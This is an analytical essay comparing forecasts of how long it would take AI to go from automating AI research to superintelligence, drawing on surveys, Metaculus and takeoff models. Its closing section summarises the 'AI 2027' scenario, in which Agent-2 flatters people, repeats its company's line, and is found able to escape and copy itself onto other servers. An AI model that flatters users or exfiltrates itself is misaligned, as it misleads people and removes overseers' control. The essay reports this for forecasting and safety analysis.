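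He also points out that a very short gap leaves no time to learn from real use. Google's Waymo project has existed in some form for about 20 years, and it improves its cars by watching how each version performs on real roads. When it rented a parking lot next to two apartment buildings in San Francisco, the idle cars gathered there at night and honked at one another, which its developers had evidently not anticipated. In *AI 2027*, AI has to become superhuman at biology with little help from biologists, and at business strategy with little chance to run a business. One reader of Newman's essay added that every other skill needs its own experiments, just as AI research does.

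Faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments that depend on real-world feedback. Suppose an AI needs five rounds of feedback from real companies to master management, and each round takes three months (both figures are invented). It will need 15 months, however quickly it thinks between rounds. It could try many things at once in each round, but it would still have to wait three months for the results.

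But people also have to wait for feedback. A chief executive might see the results of a few dozen major decisions in a career. To be superhuman at management, an AI only has to learn much more than people do from the evidence available, and it could begin with the records of thousands of companies. Those records may not be good enough, because they often leave out what people knew when they made a decision and can't show what would have happened if those people had chosen differently.

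Some fields may also have less room for improvement than others. Newman mentions an argument that nobody could do much better than the best people at messy tasks such as forecasting and persuasion. If that's true, superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it, which covers "virtually all" cognitive tasks, might be impossible no matter how long an AI has to learn.

The AI Futures Project's model doesn't represent these data problems separately. It assumes that progress on data keeps pace with algorithms. Lifland guessed that modeling data separately would slightly delay the date by which he expects AI to automate coding, at least if companies couldn't rely fully on synthetic data. The data problem could be worse after AI automates coding, because code is unusually easy to generate and test.

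### What if research comes last?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. They argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research requires much more than abstract reasoning. They reviewed 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, including just one of the five most important. The others require things like handling tissue samples, using specialized equipment and directing long studies.

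Medical science is a favorable example for them, since AI researchers, unlike medical scientists, do nearly all their work on computers. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that companies will automate AI research early because the incentive is strong, the data is easy to get and the work is mostly cognitive. They agree that AI research takes a broad set of abilities, which would transfer to other fields. So both sides think that skill at AI research goes together with skill at other work, but they disagree about whether companies will automate AI research or other work first.

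Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over jobs gradually, over several years or even decades. Most of that time would pass before research was fully automated. If they are right, the first SAR will arrive later but have less left to learn, which could shorten the gap between automated research and superintelligence. They do not estimate the length of that gap, but they do expect AI eventually to outperform people at nearly all economically valuable activities.

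Erdil and Barnett also argue that research and development contributes less to the economy than people think. They estimate that it accounts for only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in US labor productivity since 1988. They expect AI to create most of its value by doing other kinds of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland find that plausible but think automated research would still unlock huge capabilities in a short time. Their reply seems right, since research could be a small part of the economy and still determine how fast AI improves. Erdil and Barnett's stronger objection to a fast takeoff is that AI research needs both researchers and compute for experiments.

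In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten. He doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than other remote work, because real workplaces are messy in ways that coding exercises aren't.

He also thinks AI's advantage over people shrinks as it takes on tasks that human brains are good at. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of multi-step research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. He therefore expects the first AI able to do all remote work to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year could buy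 about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

Those 20 years start in April 2025, so they can't be compared directly with the nine months in *AI 2027*. They end roughly when AI matches top experts (TED-AI), which is still short of superintelligence. Lifland told AXRP that getting from there to AI far better than the top experts could take a while, especially without a very fast software explosion. Erdil considers such an explosion unlikely. He gave about a 10% chance that, in the following decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while compute supply no more than doubled.

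But he finds it quite plausible that progress will become very fast once AI has automated much of the economy, because the whole economy could then produce more chips and data. He doesn't estimate how long superintelligence would take after that.

Erdil's 20-year median also depends on AI revenue growth slowing. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people can do remotely, and assumed AI would earn that much once it did all of that work. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $20 trillion in about five years. Erdil could be right that growth this fast won't last, but without a slowdown his method gives a much earlier date.

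### Ability and its effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether superintelligence is a useful way to think about AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They think the speed at which people and institutions adapt determines how fast AI changes society, so they don't need to estimate the time from a SAR to ASI.

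Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect human and organizational change to limit how fast society is transformed. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They ask whether testing could also become faster, perhaps through more computer simulation.

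This forecast of delayed effects has no dates, and it is compatible with a short gap in capability. A superintelligent medical researcher would probably still need clinical trials to show that a drug works, but slow trials wouldn't stop an AI company from building its next system. *AI 2027* also separates capability from its effects. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario has an intelligence explosion in 2027 and an industrial explosion, with robots building more robots, in 2028.

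Slow adoption would lengthen the capability gap only if AI has to learn from being used. If a hospital keeps AI away from its patients, the AI gets no feedback there on which of its decisions were wrong. But if AI can learn medicine well enough from records and simulations, the hospital's caution delays the benefits of AI without delaying gains in its capability.

### Checkable and open-ended work

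Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Mathematics and coding have the fastest feedback, so an AI can practice them an enormous number of times entirely within a data center. METR's time horizons, which mostly measure work of this kind, were growing about tenfold a year in 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents produced. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. These early results are evidence that skill at checkable tasks doesn't automatically bring skill at open-ended ones, which counts against Lifland's argument about fuzzy judgment, at least for current models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with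 better models.

They are weaker evidence about what happens after a SAR, because an AI can't become one without getting good at open-ended work such as choosing what to study. A company that had trained such an AI would already have solved part of the problem Newman describes. The solution might not work in every field, though. An AI researcher can often run a small experiment in a week, while a clinical trial takes years and a business strategy can take as long to succeed or fail. A training method that relies on thousands of quick experiments would help much less with medicine or management.

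The order of events may become clear soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which replaced the group's August forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They changed their forecast mainly because of METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. They calculate that the part of that speedup due to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

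If a SAR arrived in 2027, AI would probably have taken over AI research while people still did most other remote work, the reverse of what Erdil and Barnett expect. The SAR would still have many other fields to master. But METR's estimate applies most clearly to well-specified tasks, where AI was already improving fastest, so it is weaker evidence of when AI will be able to do the open-ended part of research.

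## What do surveys and prediction markets say about the gap?

Most of the forecasts so far come from a small circle of people who build models of AI progress or argue about them. Surveys reach many more AI researchers, and prediction platforms collect estimates from anyone who wants to take part. The surveys measure from a later point than automated AI research, when AI can do nearly all human work, and the main prediction platform measures from an earlier point. They all measure time or speed, and no known survey or platform collects estimates of how many successor systems companies would build along the way.

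### Ten percent within two years

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied (31%). Respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then estimated the probability that AI far better than every human in most professions would follow. The median estimate was 10% within 2 years and 75% within 30 years.

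The 75% depends heavily on who replied. The largest group, 72 people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, gave a median of 90%. The 29 who replied from a list of the most cited AI authors gave a median of 50%, and only 5% for the two-year horizon.

The research group AI Impacts has since asked AI researchers a similar question three times. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 people and got 352 responses, according to Slate Star Codex (2017). The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading venues, a response rate of 15%. These surveys use a stricter starting point, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Only some respondents got the question about AI "vastly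 better than humans".

| Survey | Number who answered | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Up to 170 | 10% | 75% |
| 2016 | About 214 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | About 282 | 10% | 60% |

(One sentence in the 2023 paper gives the longer period as 20 years, but its table of results says 30.)

Fitting a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years to the answers in these surveys gives a rough estimate of the median gap, which the surveys don't report. The estimate is about 12 years for the 2012–13 answers and about 19 years for the 2023 answers.

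Lifland's median of two years from the automated coder to superintelligence is much shorter than the survey implies. HLMI should come later than that coder, so he must give at least a 50% chance to superintelligence within two years of HLMI, if he and the survey mean the same thing by superintelligence. The median researcher gives it 10%. The meanings may differ, since his definition excludes physical work and the survey doesn't.

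AI Impacts also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years once AI does nearly all research and development. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance of explosive technological progress was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, calls explosive progress after HLMI "possible but improbable", which fits the two-year estimate but not the 30-year one.

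These answers barely moved between 2016 and 2023, even though the combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the last two surveys alone. Researchers may have changed their minds about when AI would reach human level but had no reason to revise their views on what happens next. Or perhaps many of them had never thought much about the second question and picked a round number.

### Surveys since 2025

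Newer surveys are more closely related to automated research, but they cover the speed of progress rather than superintelligence. In a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

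The forecasters then supposed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' barely changed, at 20.5%. Specialists thought the speedup more likely than not only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and even then some superforecasters doubted the speedup would happen. With 18 participants, one or two different answers could shift these medians noticeably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the pilot when discussing how much experts disagree about automated research.

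The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a large recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The institute's report on the April and May 2026 round, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. The published results don't include a question about how long superintelligence would take after AGI.

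Interviews help explain why numerical forecasts are scarce. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. The interviewees' predictions were similar up to the point where AI develops AI by itself, and diverged after it. One researcher at an AI company compared the singularity to an event horizon, beyond which it is impossible to see. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

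*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is a joint statement, not a survey, by 22 authors including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Pachocki. It is similarly cautious, describing the size and duration of any speedup as uncertain.

### Months on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question about almost exactly this gap. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI would arrive.

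| Reading | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12.1 to 141.6 months | 283 |
| Between those dates, judging by the number of forecasters | 29.9 months | 8.2 to 120 months | 320 |
| October 2025 | 32.8 months | 9.5 to 135 months | 332 |
| 2026 | 28.1 months | 8.5 to 117 months | 357 |

The median has fallen by a third since casens's Metaculus question had 283 forecasters, but the spread is still wide. Half of the probability lies outside the range from less than nine months to almost ten years. When the question had 320 forecasters, Metaculus showed a 12% chance that the gap would be more than 50 years.

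Both ends of this gap are defined differently from the AI Futures Project's. A weak AGI has to pass tests such as a Turing test at the level of an old chatbot competition and a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns. It doesn't have to do any research, so the gap could begin well before AI research is automated. To count as superintelligent, an AI must match the best humans at every task people could do in 2021, or be able to learn to do so within seven days. It doesn't have to far surpass them, but the tasks include professional sports and cooking.

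A reader commenting on Grilo's (2025) post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* argued that a system that clearly isn't generally intelligent could pass the weak AGI tests. The reader also thought the ambiguity might prevent Metaculus from ever settling the question.

Metaculus also has a question about the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle", which only has to answer questions. Its median was 22.4 months in October 2025, about ten months shorter than the median for superintelligent AI. An earlier reading of Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) was 19.1 months.

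Prediction markets add very little. In Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, traders bet on when AGI will be followed within six months by a superintelligence that disrupts society. Only about 20 people had traded, and the prices implied a 1.3% chance before 2025 but a 1.2% chance before 2026, even though the second period includes the first. The 20% price for "before 2030" also depends on both whether takeoff will be fast and when it will happen, so it could be low even if traders expect a fast takeoff in 2035.

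Another problem with markets is that their prices will understate the chance of a fast takeoff if enough traders think they would not survive to collect their winnings. When Grilo offered to bet $10,000 that superintelligence, as Metaculus defines it, would not arrive by the end of 2028, one reader replied that anyone who expects superintelligence to kill them gains nothing by winning.

### Reading the answers

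Subtracting one median date from another exaggerates this gap, as it did with Lifland's dates. In 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for a more demanding "general AI", 38 months later. But forecasters asked directly about the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence, which is harder still, put it at only 28 months. Different people also answered the two questions, with about 1,900 forecasting the date of general AI and 357 forecasting the gap.

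Subtracting the medians is just as misleading about how the gap has changed over time. In October 2025, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) had a median of October 2027 for weak AGI, and the median for general AI was June 2033, 68 months later. By 2026 the difference between the two medians had almost halved, but the direct forecast of the gap had fallen only from 32.8 months to 28.1.

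Small changes in wording can matter even more. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when they could do every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and Grilo quotes the result of combining both questions as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

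The format of a question also affects forecasts. Researchers who were asked to name the year by which HLMI was 50% likely put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away. AI Impacts asked about the gap in the second way, with fixed periods of 2 and 30 years. If the effect is the same there, asking for a number of years would have produced a shorter estimate.

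*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the Forecasting Research Institute misreported one of the survey's results. The institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 to describe AI progress, but it reported the answers as the chance of rapid progress. A panelist who was sure that progress would be slow, but expected a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid", should have answered 20%. The institute later corrected its report.

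Questions about the gap are also conditional on an earlier milestone, usually with no date specified. Suppose a researcher thinks human-level AI is equally likely to come in 2028, with superintelligence a year later, or in 2070, with superintelligence 40 years later (these figures are invented). The researcher will give a 50% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. But if human-level AI arrives in 2028, the researcher should raise that to nearly 100%.

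The 2023 median of 10% came from a group whose combined forecast put HLMI at 2047. The same people might have given a higher figure if asked to assume that HLMI would arrive in 2028, because early success would suggest that AI is easier to improve than they had thought. The AI Futures Model also links early arrival to fast takeoff.

### How good are these forecasters?

The 2016 respondents did well at first. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their forecasts in 2023 and found that they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90% range.

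More recent forecasts have mostly been too slow. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. (That was 5 problems out of 15, and earlier models had solved 3 between them.)

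The forecasts missed by more in mathematics. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve such problems. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*).

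Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

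This is good evidence that the same groups' dates for AGI are too late. It is much weaker evidence about the gap, because none of those forecasts tested the things that determine its length, such as how quickly research gets harder or how well AI researchers cope with scarce compute. A forecaster could predict benchmark scores and revenue accurately by extending trends that depend on ever more chips and staff, and still be wrong about what happens when AI does the research. Faster progress than expected also doesn't show that research is easier than expected, because companies may have spent more.

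Nobody has a track record on the gap itself. A two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, a bullish forecast from 2024, graded its benchmark predictions but listed the intelligence explosion it predicted for 2027–29 as pending. Todd's results are still a reason to give the specialists in METR's pilot somewhat more weight than the superforecasters, because the pilot was about the pace of AI progress, which superforecasters have underestimated more than specialists have. They are a weaker reason to doubt the researchers' 10%, which is about a period that hasn't begun.

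## How do the forecasts compare on a common scale?

Median estimates of the gap range from about a year, in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, to roughly 19 years, as implied by the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and the rest arises because forecasters measure different stretches of progress or use units that seem the same but aren't.

### Lining up the milestones

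| Stretch | Who has forecast it |
|---|---|
| Partial to full automation | Davidson (2023), GATE, METR |
| Automated coding to superintelligence | *AI 2027* (from the superhuman coder), AI Futures Model (from the automated coder) |
| Automated AI research onward | Davidson and Houlden, with no fixed end point |
| Human-level AI to superintelligence | Davidson (2023), surveys of AI researchers |
| Weak AGI to superintelligence | Metaculus |

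GATE and METR's model end about where the gap begins, so they can't be used to check forecasts of its length. In 2023, Davidson expected about three years from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, then less than a year to superintelligence. The nine months in *AI 2027* start partway through his three-year period and end at superintelligence, so neither of his figures can be compared directly with them.

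The AI Futures Project's forecasts start at two different points. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, the model put the automated coder (AC) in late 2030 and the superhuman coder (SC) in December 2031. Although the first date is a median over many runs and the second comes from a single run with median settings, starting from AC seems to add about a year.

The April 2025 forecast gave a 50% chance of getting from SC to superintelligence (ASI) within about a year. The December model gives 38% for the same period, according to the AI Futures Project, and 26% if the period starts at AC. So about half of the drop from 50% to 26% comes from a change in the model, and the other half from the earlier starting point.

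The forecasts also have different end points. Lifland told AXRP that his median time from AC to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI) is 15 months, and his median from AC to ASI is two years. Metaculus's "superintelligent AI" only has to match the best humans, so it is closer to TED-AI than to ASI.

Davidson's AGI is easier to reach than TED-AI in that it needs only the skill of an ordinary professional, but harder in that it needs enough chips to replace everyone who does the work. A TED-AI has to be able to do any 10% of remote jobs using half of the AI computing power in the United States, but it never has to do all remote jobs at once.

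Even the definition of ASI changed between April and December. Both versions require an AI to exceed the best human by twice the gap between the median professional and the best. In December, the AI Futures Project redefined the median professional as the median person among everyone who took the SAT, a US college entrance exam, supposing they had all trained for the job. That group is less selective than a real profession, so its median is lower and the AI must exceed the best human by a larger margin.

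Forecasters also make different assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed that companies go as fast as technically feasible, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The survey asked researchers to assume only that human-level AI arrives at some point, so their answers may allow for regulation, war or a deliberate pause.

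The cleanest comparison comes from forecasters at FutureSearch, who answered questions about Kokotajlo and Lifland's milestones. For the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent one (SIAR), their median was one year, with a range of about 1 to 25 months. The main forecast had a median of 3.6 months and an 80% range from two weeks to 56 years. The FutureSearch forecasters therefore expected a slower typical case but saw a long stall as much less likely. The comparison is limited because only three of them answered.

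### How big was the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4?

A familiar unit would help with forecasts that measure progress in effective compute. OpenAI used about 70 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-3, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. But its algorithms had improved as well, so the jump in effective compute was larger:

jump = 70 × (yearly algorithmic gain)^(years between the models)

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, about 2.8 years apart. The yearly gain from algorithms is harder to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it by measuring how much a family of models improves with extra compute, then calculating how much extra compute would have produced each year's improvement. If compute helps a family only a little, the same improvement counts as a bigger gain from algorithms. Based on Meta's LLaMA models, the estimates are fivefold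 or eightfold a year, depending on the method. Based on LLaMA 2, both methods give fourfold, though the 95% interval for one runs from no gain to tenfold.

An older estimate is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. It is based on the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Gain over 2.8 years | Jump in effective compute | Orders of magnitude |
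|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 13-fold | 900-fold | 3.0 |
| 4-fold | 50-fold | 3,400-fold | 3.5 |
| 5-fold | 90-fold | 6,300-fold | 3.8 |
| 8-fold | 340-fold | 24,000-fold | 4.4 |

A reasonable central figure is 3.5 orders of magnitude, with a range from 3.0 to 4.4. This assumes that OpenAI's algorithms improved at the same rate as the field's, that the rate was steady, and that the models' algorithms were as far apart in time as their announcements. It also assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes that last assumption for lack of data, and notes that progress might be faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21. Gundlach and colleagues found that the rate depends strongly on which older algorithm researchers compare against, so the true uncertainty is wider than the table shows.

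### Years and orders of magnitude as jumps

Davidson and Houlden count a year of progress as a tenfold increase in effective compute. (Kokotajlo and Lifland, describing the work before its release, put three years at three to four orders of magnitude.) Dividing by the size of the jump gives:

| Quantity | Orders of magnitude | GPT-3-to-GPT-4 jumps | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years of progress | 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
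| Davidson's gap from 20% to 100% of tasks | 4 | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| GATE's gap from first increase to full automation | 6 | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Ten years of progress | 10 | 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.4 |

The ranges account only for uncertainty about the size of a jump. Davidson's gap is also uncertain and could be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude, which widens his range to 0.2–2.7 jumps.

Dividing by the 70-fold rise in raw compute would give counts about twice as large as these, with three years of progress counting as 1.6 jumps. But that would compare a total that includes better algorithms with a jump that excludes them.

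OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so, as a rough check, three years of ordinary progress should be about one jump. Benchmark scores are also consistent with this. The AI Futures Project now estimates that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by 15 points a year, and by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, 15 points is almost exactly a tenfold increase in effective compute.

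Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress, or nearly three such steps. Davidson's 2023 report was more modest. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarize it as giving a 65% chance that software progress accelerates by itself after full automation, with a median gain in that case of two to three orders of magnitude, or somewhat less than one step.

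Nobody knows how many jumps superintelligence requires. Another 3,400-fold increase also may not improve a much more capable system as much as the first one improved GPT-3. The AI Futures Project's August update calls it "increasingly fraught" to treat capability as determined by a single quantity of training compute.

### Where conversion fails

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate 118 human-only years from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. This figure can't be compared with Davidson and Houlden's years of progress, because it assumes that staff and chips stay fixed, while Davidson and Houlden's years come from a period when both grew quickly.

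Suppose research inputs triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate they have, and the pace of research rises in proportion. A company would then finish 118 frozen years of work in:

ln(1 + 118 × ln 3) / ln 3 ≈ 4.4 years

In the other direction, three years with growing inputs would equal about 24 years with frozen inputs, and ten would equal about 54,000. Because the ratio depends so heavily on the length of the period, no single factor converts one kind of year into the other.

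The figure of 4.4 years isn't a usable conversion either. Tripling the number of researchers and chips probably wouldn't triple the pace, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Also, about half of the progress Davidson and Houlden count in a year comes from larger training runs, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rule out.

Milestones defined by comparison with people pose a different problem, because the step from one to the next, such as from a SAR to a SIAR, doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in compute. In the December 2025 model, with Lifland's settings, a SIAR has about 14 times the research taste of a SAR, and each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies taste by about 1.8. The step therefore takes about 4.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or 1.3 jumps. With Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings, under which taste improves faster, the same calculation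 gives 3.2 orders of magnitude.

The April 2025 forecast implies much less. In it, the step from SAR to SIAR raises the total research ever done from the equivalent of 15 years to 34. Using Lifland's later estimate of how research turns into better software, this yields only 1.1 orders of magnitude, or 0.3 jumps. The AI Futures Project's two forecasts thus differ by a factor of four on the compute needed to get from SAR to SIAR. The 1.1 figure mixes inputs from both versions, so it is only a rough guide to what the April forecast would have required. But a mismatch this large is a good reason not to assign any number of jumps to the group's forecasts.

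### The forecasts side by side

The table gives all durations in months. In the last column, "none" means that a conversion would be meaningless or would depend on a conversion rate that hasn't been measured.

| Forecast | Date | Start | End | Median | Range | Named successors | GPT-3-to-GPT-4 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | 20% of cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks | 36 | 4 to 240 (80%) | No | 1.1 (0.2 to 2.7) |
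| Davidson | 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Under 12 | Not given | No | None |
| GATE | 2025 | Automation begins to rise | Full automation | About 84, implied | Not given | No | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.0) |
| *AI 2027*, scenario | April 2025 | SC | ASI | 9 (story, not a median) | 2 to 45 ("plausible") | Agent-4 and Agent-5 | None |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | SC | ASI | 13 | 3 to over 870 (80%) | No | None |
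| FutureSearch | 2025 | SAR | SIAR | 12 | 1 to 25 | No | None |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | Automated AI research | No milestone | 12 (fixed) | Not applicable | No | 60% chance of over 0.9; 20% chance of over 2.8 |
| AI Futures Project, model with Lifland's settings | December 2025 | AC | ASI | 60 | 26% under 12; 43% under 36 | No | None |
| Lifland's own view | 2026 | AC | ASI | 24 | 20% chance of over about 120 | No | None |
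| Kokotajlo's own view | 2026 | AC | ASI | 18 | Not given | No | None |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Human-level AI at all tasks | AI vastly better than humans | About 230, fitted | 10% within 24; 60% within 360 | No | None |
| Metaculus | 2026 | Weak AGI | AI equal to the best humans | 28 | 8.5 to 117 (middle half) | No | None |

Lining up the starting milestones brings some of these forecasts closer together and moves others further apart. Lifland's two years would be shorter if he started from the superhuman coder, so this forecast is closer to his April 2025 one than it looks from the raw numbers. The gap between Lifland and the survey widens. The surveyed researchers start from a later milestone than he does, which should leave less progress to make, yet they expect it to take almost ten times as long.

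### What drives the disagreement

Much of the modelers' disagreement is about r, the returns to research. Kokotajlo and Lifland described their central case as an r of 4, well above Davidson's 1.2. But the AI Futures Project later worked backward from the April forecast and found r values of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, so the two groups were closer than they had thought. The December model's central settings correspond to an r of about 0.8.

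If the first doubling of AI R&D uplift takes a month, six doublings take 2.6 months when r is 2.77, 4.6 months when it is 1.2, and ten months when it is 0.8. Differences in returns to research can therefore make one takeoff about four times as long as another, or more if progress has to continue well beyond six doublings.

Forecasters also disagree about how far software efficiency can improve. GATE caps it at 10,000 times its 2025 level by default, which allows only about one more jump from software the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this far too low and point out that Davidson's 2023 model sets the limit at 10^12, enough for more than three such jumps.

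How well extra researchers can substitute for scarce compute may matter even more. Capping the uplift at somewhere between 3 and 30 makes the step from a SAR to superintelligence take three to seven times as long as it does with the uplifts in *AI 2027*, even if experiment compute triples annually. If past software progress came partly from having more chips for experiments, then a lower return to research and a tighter compute bottleneck are partly the same finding.

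The choice of end point matters little in the typical case but a great deal in the slow cases. In the April 2025 forecast, the median date for ASI is only five months after the median date for SIAR, but the 80% range for SIAR ends in 2034, while the range for ASI extends past 2100. The same model therefore implies that the gap will almost certainly close within a decade or so if it is measured to superhuman AI research, but has a serious chance of staying open all century if it is measured to superintelligence. The long tail for ASI depends mostly on Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about how much further an AI must improve to go from excelling at research to excelling at everything, and on their assumption that training compute stays fixed.

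Personal judgment accounts for another large part of the spread. Lifland adjusted his model's median from five years to two, which is about as large a change as replacing Davidson's returns to research with the December model's. The survey respondents gave no model, so it is unclear whether their 19 years reflects low returns, scarce compute, a stricter idea of superintelligence or an expectation that governments will step in.

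## What alignment work do the scenarios show between automated research and superintelligence?

Forecasts of the gap estimate how much time people might have to correct an AI's goals, but not how people would use that time. Scenario writers have to decide who checks each system, how long the check takes and whether it works. Their scenarios show what they think would have to go right for alignment to succeed, but can't show whether it will.

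Most of these scenarios use a plan that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever proposed at OpenAI in 2023, in which people align a system good enough to speed up alignment research, and that system helps align the next one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relied on the same idea in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in perhaps less than a year, too fast for people to do the research themselves. He wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead over China so that it could use some of that lead for safety if alignment needed more time.

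### From Agent-2 to Agent-4

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains its models to follow a document called the Spec, which lists goals and rules. The company's researchers can see how a model behaves, but they can't check whether it has adopted the Spec's goals.

The AI Futures Project describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned. It tends to flatter people, and it repeats the company's official line whenever there is one. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself onto other servers. The test measures only whether Agent-2 could do this, not whether it would want to.

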